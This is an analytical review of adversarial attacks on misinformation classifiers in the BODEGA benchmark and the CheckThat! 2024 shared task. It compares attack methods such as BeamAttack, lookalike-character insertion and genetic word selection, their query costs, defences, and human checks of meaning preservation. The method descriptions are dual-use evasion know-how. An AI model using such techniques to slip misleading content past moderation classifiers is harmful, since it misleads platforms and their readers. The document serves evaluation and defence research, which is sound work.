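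The TextTrojaners team came second with BeamAttack. Guzman Piedrahita, Fazla and Krauter (2024), in *TextTrojaners at CheckThat! 2024*, argue that greedy searches often change more words than necessary. BeamAttack ranks the words by importance and gets replacements for each from a large version of RoBERTa. It can also delete a word or leave it alone. Like TREPAT, it uses a beam search. If it keeps 10 versions and tries 30 replacements in each, it needs 300 queries for every further word.

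BeamAttack continues until several versions, usually 10, have changed the victim's decision, then submits the one with the highest BLEURT score. BODEGA's semantic score also comes from BLEURT, so BeamAttack optimises for part of its own evaluation. BERT-ATTACK doesn't, so BeamAttack has an advantage that may not reflect any difference a reader would notice.

*SINAI at CheckThat! 2024* (Valle-Aguilera, Gutiérrez-Megías et al., 2024) describes an attack that first tries inserting lookalike characters into each word separately. If no single change works, it starts again and accumulates changes. The SINAI team skipped this second stage for news and rumours to save time, which probably explains the low scores on those tasks. The attack also deletes single-character tokens, and the team attributes many of its successes on short texts to deleted punctuation. Converting lookalike characters back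 to ordinary letters would therefore stop only some of these attacks.

TurQUaz, in third place, uses a genetic algorithm to choose words, then inserts lookalike characters into them or splits them with a space. *TurQUaz at CheckThat! 2024* (Demirok, Mergen and colleagues, 2024) also tested attacks that used language models to paraphrase texts, write adversarial examples or choose the words to change. These attacks scored only 0.03 to 0.11 on fact checking, compared with 0.74 to 0.79 for the genetic algorithm. But they made fewer than three queries per text, so they could make little use of the victim's scores. TREPAT, which searches through a language model's suggestions, did much better than these attacks on the same task.

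### The leaderboard

The table shows the official ranking, with averages for each victim calculated from the organisers' results. The last column shows how much an attack's average changes from BERT to RoBERTa.

| Attack | Overall | BiLSTM | BERT | RoBERTa | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | 0.746 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.70 | −6% |
| TextTrojaners | 0.707 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.63 | −12% |
| TurQUaz | 0.486 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.35 | −28% |
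| Palöri | 0.478 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.38 | −23% |
| BERT-ATTACK (reference) | 0.426 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.34 | −22% |
| MMU_NLP | 0.385 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.37 | −6% |
| SINAI | 0.351 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.26 | −33% |
| DeepWordBug (reference) | 0.268 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.20 | −28% |

SINAI's 33% drop is doubtful. The official results give it a score of 0.44 for fact checking against RoBERTa, but Valle-Aguilera and colleagues report 0.77. The official run used only 43 queries per text, about one for each word, compared with 251 against BERT, so the submitted texts may have come from a run without the second stage. With the team's own figures, the drop would be about 15%, and SINAI would still finish last among the teams.

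### How far the gap between victims shrinks

Each cell below gives BERT-ATTACK's score, followed by the best score from any team and the name of that team.

| Task | BiLSTM | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.64 / 0.91 (TextTrojaners) | 0.60 / 0.91 (OpenFact) | 0.38 / 0.83 (OpenFact) |
| Propaganda | 0.53 / 0.70 (TextTrojaners) | 0.43 / 0.68 (OpenFact) | 0.20 / 0.62 (OpenFact) |
| Fact checking | 0.60 / 0.82 (SINAI) | 0.53 / 0.82 (SINAI) | 0.56 / 0.82 (TextTrojaners) |
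| Rumours | 0.29 / 0.84 (OpenFact) | 0.18 / 0.65 (OpenFact) | 0.17 / 0.55 (OpenFact) |
| COVID-19 | 0.50 / 0.72 (OpenFact, TextTrojaners) | 0.42 / 0.72 (OpenFact) | 0.37 / 0.72 (OpenFact) |
| Average | 0.51 / 0.80 | 0.43 / 0.76 | 0.34 / 0.71 |

The gap between the BiLSTM and RoBERTa is

BERT-ATTACK: 0.512 − 0.336 = 0.176

Best entries: 0.798 − 0.708 = 0.090

The stronger attacks cut the gap between the BiLSTM's and RoBERTa's scores by about half. RoBERTa's score is 34% lower than the BiLSTM's with BERT-ATTACK but only 11% lower with the best entries. The gap between BERT and RoBERTa also halves, from 0.096 to 0.048.

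A victim's apparent robustness depends partly on how thoroughly the attack searches. When propaganda classifiers are tested with BERT-ATTACK alone, RoBERTa appears less than half as vulnerable as BERT, but with the best entries its score is only 0.06 lower than BERT's.

Rumours are an exception. There, the gap between the BiLSTM and RoBERTa grows from 0.12 to 0.29, because the new attacks improve most against the BiLSTM. Without the rumour task, the average gap would shrink from 0.19 to 0.04.

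BERT-ATTACK's semantic scores on long texts may be too low, for the reasons discussed earlier, so the success rates are worth comparing separately. BERT-ATTACK's average success rate is 85% against the BiLSTM, 72% against BERT and 57% against RoBERTa. OpenFact's averages against the same victims are 95%, 93% and 92%. The victims rank in the same order under both attacks, but the gap between the BiLSTM and RoBERTa shrinks from 28 percentage points to 3. Part of this narrowing is a ceiling effect, because differences in success rate have to shrink as an attack approaches 100%.

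### What still makes RoBERTa harder to attack

RoBERTa's resistance is clearer in the number of queries. BeamAttack averages about 1,550 queries per text against the BiLSTM, 4,610 against BERT and 7,470 against RoBERTa. Some of the increase comes from the wider searches the team ran against RoBERTa on several tasks, but the team used them because narrower ones gave worse results.

Successful attacks on RoBERTa also tend to damage the text more. On propaganda, BeamAttack succeeds on at least 97% of sentences against every victim, but its semantic score falls from 0.80 against the BiLSTM to 0.71 against BERT and 0.55 against RoBERTa. According to *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, a later paper by the team, examples with one to three changed words are most common for the BiLSTM and least common for RoBERTa. The order is reversed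 for examples with four or more changes.

The competition had no query limit, so its results are a poor guide to what an ordinary social media user could do. BeamAttack made an average of 15,458 queries per rumour thread against RoBERTa. At 100 posts a day, attacking one thread would take five months. With a limit of 50 queries, BeamAttack was the weakest method in the TREPAT experiments. OpenFact didn't report how many queries it made, so it is unclear how much its lead depends on unlimited queries.

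Przybyła and colleagues recommend restricting access to the victim as a first defence. This should work well against BeamAttack, but less well against TurQUaz on fact checking. On that task, TurQUaz changes every decision by all three victims, with an average of 39 queries against the BiLSTM, 71 against BERT and 91 against RoBERTa. A developer could also correct split words and lookalike characters before classification, although the competition didn't test this.

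### Whether the training protects only against BERT-ATTACK

The results give no sign that adversarial training protected mainly against BERT-ATTACK, which supplied the adversarial examples. If it had, BERT-ATTACK's score should have fallen unusually far from BERT to RoBERTa. It fell by 22%, while Palöri's fell by 23% and the scores of DeepWordBug and TurQUaz, which alter or split words, fell by 28%. The training data contained no examples from DeepWordBug or TurQUaz.

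The results for individual tasks are also hard to explain by adversarial training. BERT-ATTACK's score falls by more than half on propaganda and by more than a third on news, although only a tenth of the news articles were available to produce adversarial examples. On fact checking, the organisers attacked all 172,763 training texts, but BERT-ATTACK scores slightly higher against RoBERTa than against BERT. Examples with wrong labels could be one reason.

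Other studies suggest that the concern remains. In experiments by Howe and colleagues, adversarial training didn't reliably protect against strings in a new position. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark of defences, examines training methods that alter the numbers representing each token instead of using complete adversarial texts. It reports that these methods often overfit specific attack patterns.

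We can't tell from the shared task whether adversarial training caused RoBERTa's better results, because Przybyła and colleagues didn't test a RoBERTa without it. The improvement could instead come from RoBERTa's larger pretraining data. RoBERTa also trained for two epochs on each task, compared with BERT's five, and it has a different tokeniser, which might explain why attacks on spelling became less effective.

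Training a second RoBERTa for two epochs on ordinary texts only would separate the effect of adversarial training from that of the other differences. To test whether the protection is specific to one attack, researchers could train a third copy on DeepWordBug examples and run both attacks against all three models. If each adversarially trained copy resisted only the attack it was trained on, the concern would be justified.

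### What the 2025 study of BeamAttack adds

The TextTrojaners team and a fourth researcher published the longer study of BeamAttack in 2025. Its summary reports a success rate of over 99%, but elsewhere the paper gives 6,503 successful examples, or 97.16%. On rumours, BeamAttack changes only 80% of BERT's decisions and 87% of RoBERTa's. The paper also describes BeamAttack as better than all other methods against the BiLSTM and BERT, but in its results OpenFact has a higher BODEGA score against BERT on every task except propaganda.

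Most of the scores are almost the same as in the competition. The main improvement is on propaganda against BERT, where BeamAttack's score rises from 0.62 to 0.69 with about a third as many queries. The paper is more useful for its ablations, which change one part of a method at a time to see how much it matters.

The table shows how search width affected BeamAttack's results on 30 propaganda sentences, with RoBERTa as the victim. Wider searches kept more versions and also tried more replacements for each word.

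| Versions kept | Queries per sentence | Success rate | Semantic score | BODEGA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 531 | 93% | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 1,334 | 100% | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| 40 | 3,657 | 100% | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 60 | 7,152 | 100% | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 16,500 | 100% | 0.63 | 0.55 |

Keeping 20 versions is enough to fool RoBERTa on every sentence. Keeping 100 takes 12 times as many queries and mostly makes the successful examples slightly better. Even the narrowest search scores more than twice BERT-ATTACK's 0.20 on the full set of propaganda sentences, so BeamAttack can beat it without a huge number of queries, though it still needs several hundred. The sample of 30 leaves considerable uncertainty.

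Another ablation uses LIME, a tool for explaining a model's decisions, to rank words instead of BERT-ATTACK's own method. LIME queries the victim with many altered versions of the text and fits a simple model that estimates each word's influence. On fact checking against BERT, LIME raises the BODEGA score from 0.78 to 0.80 but increases the number of queries from 733 to 5,520. On rumours against BERT, it uses nearly three times as many queries and lowers the score from 0.69 to 0.54.

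The rumour comparison may be unreliable. The simpler ranking scores 0.69 in the ablation but 0.59 on the full attack set with the same settings, so the ablation probably used a small sample. The team chose its settings using samples of 10 to 50 texts, so chance may also have influenced some of those choices.

BeamAttack scores almost the same whether it finds 10 or 20 successful versions before choosing one. None of the ablations switches off word deletion, so they don't show whether deletion helps.

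The paper also lists the words that BeamAttack inserts most often, such as "facts" (559 examples) and "advertisement" (488). This repetition suggests that the victims have learned to associate certain words with one category, regardless of the rest of the text. Developers could use a list like this to find weaknesses in their own classifiers and add suitable training examples.

### Newer defences

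More recent experiments show that defences against text attacks vary widely in effectiveness. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025) compares defences for classifiers that detect machine-written text. The word-replacement attack A2T succeeds on 45.47% of texts against an undefended detector. The paper's own defence, GREATER-D, trains the detector on examples from a purpose-built attack and reduces A2T's success rate to 5.09%. CERT-ED, which uses randomly altered copies of a text, reduces it to 6.24%.

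Some forms of adversarial training in the same comparison make the detector easier to fool than no adversarial training at all. A2T succeeds on 54.64% of texts when the detector is trained with TAVAT, which disturbs token representations during training, and on 50.10% when it is trained on paraphrases.

GREATER-D may also do worse against a stronger attack than A2T, which was the weakest in the earlier comparison of BERT with two small networks. But *Iron Sharpens Iron* tests GREATER-D with 16 kinds of attack and text alteration, a broader test than BERT-ATTACK alone.

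Another approach is to leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that flags texts someone may have tampered with. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes an attack on such detectors and tests whether adversarial training can stop it. On film reviews, with RoBERTa as the classifier, the attack lowered the detector's score from 77.1 to 11.0. Training the detector on examples from the attack raised its score under attack by only 5.4 points, to 16.4, when tested on new reviews. With two other classifiers, the improvements were 8.8 and 8.4 points.

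The training and test examples in that experiment came from the same attack method, so a mismatch between attacks can't explain the poor protection. The attack could search for new weaknesses in the retrained detector. A test that reuses the old adversarial examples would miss these weaknesses and could make the defence look much stronger than it is.

Developers can defend a classifier without retraining it by changing the input before classification. *CAMOUFLAGE* reports that simplifying the text of a claim made its language-model attack less successful against all four misinformation detectors it tested, two academic systems and two commercial services. This makes sense because simplification can remove the unusual phrasing that an attack depends on. It could also remove a qualification that determines whether a claim is true, so developers would need to measure accuracy on ordinary claims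 as well.

Planted evidence and hidden instructions remain a risk for verification systems built around large language models. In their 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues list protecting these systems against manipulation as one of three main open challenges.

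## Checking the scores against human readers

The automatic scores are based on the assumption that a modified text similar enough to the original keeps its meaning and its correct label. Researchers tested this assumption in three studies on BODEGA's tasks by having people judge the texts. In the largest study, on fact checking, the attacks with the highest BODEGA scores did not preserve the original meaning in about 90% of their successful examples.

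### The best examples in BODEGA

Przybyła and colleagues started with BERT-ATTACK's untargeted attacks on the BiLSTM and took the 20 examples with the highest BODEGA scores in each task. They sorted these 80 texts by how much the edits had changed.

| Category | Effect of the edit | News | Propaganda | Fact checking | Rumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonymous | The meaning is identical | 6 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
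| Typographic | A few characters differ, as in a typo | 0 | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Grammatical | The syntax differs and may be wrong | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Small change of meaning | The label probably still applies | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Local | The meaning changes, but only in a few minor sentences | 13 | – | – | 2 |
| Large change of meaning | The label may no longer apply | 1 | 0 | 5 | 8 |

They count only the last category as failures, so 66 of the 80 examples (82.5%) preserved the meaning. These include all 20 propaganda sentences and 19 of the news articles, but only 15 of the fact-checking texts and 12 of the rumour threads.

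In the propaganda task, a typical edit replaced "homes" with "houses" in a sentence about hurricane damage. In fact checking, changing a comma to a question mark was sometimes enough to change the classifier's output. Replies in a rumour thread tend to drift off topic, so they rarely repeat the main message the way later text in a news article does. Changing a word or two can therefore alter what the whole thread conveys.

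In one of the fact-checking failures, the claim and the evidence both dated the film *Hannah and Her Sisters* to 1986. BERT-ATTACK changed the claim's year to 1987, which the evidence contradicts, so a classifier that switched from "supported" to "refuted" would be right both times. But with only one digit changed, the example still ranks among the best 20 of about 350 successes.

The 82.5% is a best case, because the 20 examples are only the top 5% or 6% of BERT-ATTACK's successes in each task. Przybyła and colleagues take the figure to confirm the high BODEGA scores. But they didn't label any low-scoring examples, so their check can't show whether higher-scoring examples preserve meaning better.

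### The shared task's annotators

For the InCrediblAE shared task, Przybyła and colleagues limited the human evaluation to attacks on RoBERTa in the fact-checking task, which they considered the hardest to score automatically. They randomly selected 100 successful examples from each of the six teams.

One participant and one organiser judged each pair of texts, with the differences highlighted. They decided whether the modified text preserved the meaning, changed it or made no sense, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. If they disagreed, another organiser gave a third judgement. If all three differed, the most confident answer counted.

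The first two annotators' agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa, was 0.52. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the final results, 48% of the 600 pairs preserved the meaning. If nearly all the others had changed it, chance agreement would be about 50%, and a kappa of 0.52 would mean that the annotators disagreed on about 24% of the pairs, which is a lot for a question that sounds simple.

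The table compares the human readers' judgements with the automatic results for the same task and victim. The last column multiplies the success rate by the share of examples that preserved the meaning.

| Team | Success rate | Semantic score | BODEGA score | Meaning preserved | Corrected success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMU_NLP | 68% | 0.78 | 0.51 | 96% | 65% |
| TurQUaz | 100% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 62% | 62% |
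| SINAI | 50% | 0.89 | 0.44 | 99% | 50% |
| Palöri | 100% | 0.68 | 0.66 | 14% | 14% |
| OpenFact | 100% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners | 100% | 0.84 | 0.82 | 7% | 7% |

The results mostly varied with the type of edit. SINAI used lookalike characters and MMU_NLP combined them with word replacements, while the bottom three teams replaced whole words. According to Przybyła and colleagues, TextTrojaners chose replacements that suited the context without considering the original word, and its deletions sometimes left nonsense. TurQUaz inserted spaces into words, which made many of its texts unreadable.

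Annotator disagreement can't explain a gap between 99% and 7%. But the word-replacement results differ greatly from BODEGA's own check, where 15 of 20 fact-checking examples passed. BODEGA's check used the best examples, while the shared task used random ones, with different attacks and victim classifiers. The shared task's guidelines were also stricter. They count any changed name, place or year as a change of meaning, whereas BODEGA's check accepts small changes of meaning.

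### Whether the scores predict human judgements

Spearman's rank correlation measures how similarly two scores rank the same teams. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of teams and d is the difference between a team's two ranks. TextTrojaners ranks first by BODEGA score and last by preserved meaning, so its d is 5. The squared differences for all six teams add up to 68, which gives

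ρ = 1 − (6 × 68) / (6 × 35) ≈ −0.94

For the semantic score, the squared differences add up to 32 and the correlation is 0.09.

Only 6 of the 720 possible rankings of six teams are this close to a complete reversal, so the −0.94 is unlikely to be chance. The 0.09 is much less certain. With six teams, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, so these data can't rule out a moderate relationship. The teams are also not independent, because several used similar methods, and the comparison is in effect between editing characters and replacing words.

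The BODEGA score and the human judgements move in opposite directions, largely because of the success rate, which varies more than the semantic score. An attack that freely changes facts succeeds on almost every fact-checking text, and only the semantic score can penalise it.

That penalty is too small. TextTrojaners has the second-highest semantic score, 0.84, although 93% of its examples failed the human check. MMU_NLP has a lower semantic score, 0.78, but 96% of its examples passed. TextTrojaners' attack selects its output by BLEURT score, which seems to have raised that score without improving the texts for human readers.

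On fact checking, the average semantic score is not a valid way to rank attacks that edit characters against attacks that replace words. It may still be useful for comparing versions of a single text. The organisers have released the annotations, so researchers could test this by calculating the BLEURT score of each of the 600 pairs.

Replacing BLEURT with another standard measure may not be enough. In the BODEGA paper, Przybyła and colleagues say they tried BERTScore and models that compare sentences, but found no decisive evidence that any measure was better. They suggest weighting the components of the score differently for each type of text, but finding the right weights would require an annotation study.

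### What the corrected success rate means

The corrected success rate estimates the share of all attacked texts for which a team changed the victim's decision and kept the meaning. For MMU_NLP, it is 0.68 × 0.96 ≈ 0.65. The 3-point gap between MMU_NLP and TurQUaz is too small to show which team did better, because TurQUaz's 62% has a margin of error of about ±10 points.

SINAI's 50% may be too low, because the team's own BODEGA score of 0.77 for this scenario would correspond to a success rate of about 90%. If annotators still accepted 99% of the examples, SINAI would lead by a wide margin. But the additional examples would probably contain more altered characters and be harder to read.

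The organisers didn't include BERT-ATTACK in the human check, so it is unclear whether the best new entries improve on it for this task. BERT-ATTACK succeeded on 79% of the same texts, with a BODEGA score of 0.56. If annotators had accepted more than about 14% of its examples, its corrected success rate would be higher than OpenFact's.

The correction may also be too harsh, because the annotators judged whether the meaning stayed the same, not whether the correct label did. If an attack changes a film's release date in the evidence for a claim about its director, the meaning changes, but the evidence still supports or refutes the claim as before. The annotators would have rejected this example, although it would be a valid test of the classifier.

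These results may not hold for the other tasks. A wrong place name made little difference to the partisan article about Aleppo, so the teams that replaced words would probably do much better on news.

### Linguists' preferences for TREPAT

Przybyła and colleagues added a human comparison to their 50-query experiments with TREPAT. For each combination of task and victim, they randomly selected 20% of the texts on which both TREPAT and the best competing attack had succeeded. Two linguists compared the two modified versions of each text with the original, without knowing which attack had produced which version. They chose the version that preserved the meaning better and the one that sounded more natural.

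| Task | Comparisons | Preferred TREPAT for meaning | Preferred TREPAT for naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 44 | 75% | 59% |
| Propaganda | 165 | 64% | 53% |
| Fact checking | 100 | 66% | 40% |
| Rumours | 41 | 69% | 52% |

Both linguists judged the same quarter of the texts. When both expressed a preference, they agreed 75% of the time on meaning and 63% on naturalness. With two options, they would agree about 50% of the time by chance, so these figures correspond to kappas of roughly 0.50 and 0.26. The preference for TREPAT on meaning is larger than sampling error in every task. None of the naturalness results is clearly different from an even split.

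The fact-checking texts again include the claim about *Hannah and Her Sisters*, and BERT-ATTACK made the same change, from 1986 to 1987. TREPAT kept the year but clumsily repeated the word "American". TREPAT's version is less natural but much closer in meaning to the original, which matches the linguists' preferences on this task.

The semantic score misses some of what the linguists noticed. On propaganda, the average scores of full TREPAT and BERT-ATTACK are within 0.02 of each other against every victim, but the linguists preferred TREPAT for meaning in 64% of cases. On news, the random-order version of BERT-ATTACK has a much lower semantic score than TREPAT, and the linguists also preferred TREPAT. The unexplained gap in semantic scores on long texts therefore probably reflects, in part, a real difference in meaning, although preferences can't show how large that difference is.

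Because these comparisons are relative, the linguists could prefer TREPAT's version of a text even if both versions had changed the meaning. We therefore can't use the 64% to 75% as the share of texts that kept their meaning when correcting a success rate.

### What readers notice without the original

In both the shared task and the TREPAT study, annotators saw the original text with the changes highlighted, whereas social media users see only the modified text. Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that readers may ignore a message that looks distorted, for example because of oddly shaped letters, and that the shared task didn't measure this. They still interpret SINAI's 99% as evidence that lookalike characters can deceive the eye. Because the changes were highlighted, the figure shows only that annotators could still work out the meaning.

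The survey of 378 people in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* came closer to ordinary reading because participants saw film and service reviews one at a time, without the originals. They suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the adversarial reviews, and they identified 52.38% of the altered words. Because the questionnaire had mentioned computer-altered texts, participants were probably more suspicious than usual.

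Readers also judged whether each review was positive or negative, so guessing would be right half the time. They answered correctly 88.8% of the time for unmodified reviews, 85.9% for TextFooler, 71.1% for BERT-ATTACK and 55.4% for CLARE, which OpenFact used in fact checking. BERT-ATTACK and TextFooler both succeed on an average of 72% of BODEGA's propaganda sentences, so if a similar difference in accuracy appeared there, TextFooler would produce more valid examples. The survey used only reviews and word-based attacks, so it can't show how suspicious readers would be of lookalike characters.

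*BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) also found problems with meaning in word-replacement attacks. For every attack, crowd workers tended to disagree that the replacements preserved the meaning, whether or not they saw the surrounding text. The researchers concluded that choosing replacements from the top 48 or 50 words a language model predicts doesn't work without an additional check on word similarity.

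*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) compared examples in which people chose the replacement words with those from TextFooler, BAE, SememePSO and the genetic algorithm. The human examples were no more natural than those from the best algorithms and no better at preserving sentiment, although people needed far less trial and error to find them. Some of the examples' awkwardness may therefore come from the restriction to single-word replacements.

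However, in *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), a study of attacks on automated peer review, readers had difficulty finding synonym replacements in scientific papers even after the researchers had told them about the attack. A paper has much more text to search than a short review, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. For the same reason, edits may be less noticeable in BODEGA's news articles than in its propaganda sentences.

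### Language models as judges

Human judgements are expensive, so researchers increasingly ask language models whether two texts mean the same thing. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) was an early test of language models as judges of adversarial news titles. It raised the concern that the models may not have seen such abnormal texts in training.

Two more recent studies measured how well a language model agrees with people. Both concern attacks that reword a prompt to make a chatbot give false answers. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compared a judge with two annotators on 150 examples and found kappas of 0.680 and 0.639 for equivalence of meaning. The judge performed consistently on texts from two models, so there was no sign that it favoured its own output.

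In *SECA* (2025), the kappas were similar, at 0.735 and 0.629, but all of the judge's errors were false acceptances. It accepted every pair that the human annotators accepted. The two annotators rejected 23% and 32% of the pairs it accepted.

This bias matters most for attacks that usually change the meaning. The published accuracy and precision imply that the judge accepted about 25% to 32% of the pairs that a human rejected. If it made the same errors on OpenFact's fact-checking examples, of which 11% preserved the meaning, it would accept all of those and 25% to 32% of the rest, for a total of 33% to 40%. OpenFact's corrected success rate would then look at least three times as high as it should. A kappa from one study therefore may not apply to another task or attack.

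### A sampling procedure

*Beyond Global Scalars* (2026), a study of detectors for machine-written text, uses an adaptable combination of automatic and human checks. The researchers divided their examples into groups, sampled 2,000 pairs across them, scored these with BERTScore and GPT-4o, and had three people rate 300 pairs. They concluded that at least 92% of the rewrites were fluent and stayed on topic. Staying on topic is too loose a standard for fact checking, because changing a film's release year from 1986 to 1987 keeps a claim on topic but alters its meaning.

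For BODEGA, a workable procedure would be to

1. draw 100 original texts at random for each task, with fixed shares of short and long texts and of credible and non-credible ones,
2. run every attack on these same texts against every victim,
3. show a sample of the modified texts to ordinary readers, mixed with unmodified ones and without highlighting, and ask whether each looks altered,
4. have two trained annotators compare every successful example with its original, without knowing the attack or the victim, and
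5. bring in a third annotator for disagreements and report kappa separately for each task.

In a targeted test, the sample should contain only non-credible texts that every victim classifier labels correctly. The propaganda task may have fewer than 100 such texts, in which case researchers can use them all.

Using the same original texts throughout prevents one victim or attack from looking better because it received easier texts. It also makes the corrected success rate simpler to calculate. If an attack changes the victim's decision on 80 of the 100 texts and the annotators accept 50 of those 80, the corrected rate is 50 out of 100, or 50%, with a margin of error of about ±10 points. Halving that margin would take 400 texts.

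The annotators should answer two questions about each pair. The first is whether the edit preserves the meaning. Morris and colleagues recommend asking this directly instead of asking how similar the texts are, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and requiring an average of at least 4. The second is whether the original label still applies:

- For fact checking, does the evidence still support or refute the claim as before?
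- For propaganda, does the sentence still use a manipulative technique, or still avoid one?
- For rumours, does the first post still spread the same unconfirmed story?
- For COVID-19 tweets, does the tweet still support the false claim?
- For news, is the article still as partisan as the original? The official label can't answer this, because it belongs to the publisher.

Annotators should also rate a few pairs of identical texts as a control. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), crowd workers rated such pairs, and the researchers suspected that longer texts made it harder to recognise that two texts were the same. If annotators give identical news articles less than the top score, low ratings for modified articles partly reflect the difficulty of reading them.

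Testing three attacks against four victims on four tasks would produce at most 4,800 successful examples, or about 2,900 if the attacks succeed 60% of the time. The shared task's organisers allowed an hour for 100 pairs. At that speed, having two annotators judge each of the 2,900 pairs would take about 58 hours in total, plus extra time for news articles. Researchers without that much time could have people judge a random sample from each combination of task, victim and attack, and have a language model judge the rest, correcting the results for its measured errors.
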